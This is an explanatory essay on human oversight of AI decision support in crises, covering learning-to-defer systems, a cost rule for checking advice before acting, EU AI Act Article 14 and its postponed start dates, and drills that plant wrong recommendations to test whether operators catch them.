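Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, as saying that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". That is fair for a model trained on data about past weather or patients, but less so for a language-model forecaster that reads this morning's news. Human experts also learn from the past. Live tournaments do not show whether human experts or AI forecasters would do better in the first days of a crisis.

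### Training a model to pass cases to a person

Software can also decide who should handle each case. In learning to defer, developers train a model to answer cases and to choose which ones to pass to a person. For a case *x*, the ideal system passes it on when

*P*(person is right | *x*) ≥ *P*(model's best answer is right | *x*)

Suppose a model is 70% confident about each of two scans, and the doctor is right 90% of the time on scans like the first and 60% on scans like the second. The system should refer only the first scan to the doctor. Ordinary abstention would treat both scans the same because it considers only the model's confidence. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early version of learning to defer, which also considers the doctor's accuracy, was more accurate than abstention at every referral rate.

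Most such systems assume that the person's skill never changes. Mou and colleagues built one that lets skill vary during a working session and uses the person's recent results. They tested it on pictures of everyday objects, with a simulated person whose accuracy fell sharply, following that of a real annotator. It got 93.7% of answers right, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary system. Most of the gain came from learning beforehand when in a session the person tends to get worse, since withholding recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Recent results matter more when the person departs from the usual pattern, as someone might on the third night of an emergency.

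The system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them. If it stops passing cases to a tired nurse, it cannot detect when she has rested. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check, a standard technique in systems that learn as they operate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies such systems with experts whose accuracy and availability change. These checks can add errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the nurse is currently right 60% of the time, passing her 50 extra cases would cause about 15 additional errors.

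A change in the kinds of cases is more dangerous, and Mou and colleagues assume it does not happen. Suppose a new virus arrives, and a model that still reports 95% confidence is now right only half the time, while a doctor would be right 75% of the time. The system compares 75% with 95% and keeps the case instead of deferring to the doctor. Its estimate of the doctor's skill is also out of date, because it comes from patients with older diseases. Learning to defer is therefore a good way to divide routine work, but it needs a separate check for unfamiliar conditions and a person who can take back any case.

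A system that recognises the new conditions could still refer more cases than staff can review. If it normally refers 5% of 1,000 cases a day, staff review 50. If a crisis brings 1,500 cases a day and the system refers a quarter of them, staff have to review 375.

### Reversibility, time and the cost of error

Before acting on advice, a decision-maker can often pause to check it. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, *R* the damage from a wrong action that nobody can undo, and *K* the cost of the delay. Checking pays on average when

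*e* × *d* × *R* > *K*

Suppose the advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and the delay does 20 units of harm. If wrongly boarding a foreign ship does 1,000 units of lasting damage, the check prevents 80 units of damage on average and is well worth the wait. If wrongly moving food stocks wastes 50 units, the check prevents only 4 units of waste on average, so officials should start moving the food and check the advice while it is on the way.

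| | Seconds to decide | Hours to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let the system act, and review it afterwards (slowing trains after an earthquake alert) | Act on the advice, and keep checking (moving food stocks) |
| Hard to undo | Decide in advance what the system may do (shutting down a chemical plant) | Require an independent source and a named person's reasons (boarding a ship) |

The effects of doing nothing can also be irreversible. A town that waits for a second opinion on a flood may lose its only road out, so *K* should include the full harm from delay. The rule also depends on an estimate of *e*, which is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In those conditions, a cautious user should assume a higher chance of error than the advisor's record suggests.

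### What the law requires, and whether seconds are enough

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include prioritising emergency calls and emergency patients. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a chatbot that an army uses only for intelligence reports.

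These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026. According to National Law Review, this moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines.

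Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. A person with five seconds can press a stop button, but they oversee the system only if they can tell when to press it. That depends on what they already know as well as how much time they have. Hart needed only a glance at the catheter because he could see the patient and knew what dialysis meant. An official whose screen shows only the AI's conclusion could not check it even in an hour.

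The same problem affects nuclear promises. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could formally keep that promise while choosing within minutes from assessments and options that software had prepared.

An organisation can measure whether its oversight works by planting wrong recommendations in realistic drills. Oversight is useful if operators stop, say, 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, but it is a formality if they stop 5% of both. When nobody can tell wrong recommendations from right ones in the time available, people have to exercise control beforehand, by testing the system and limiting what it may do, and afterwards, by reviewing its decisions and switching it off if necessary.
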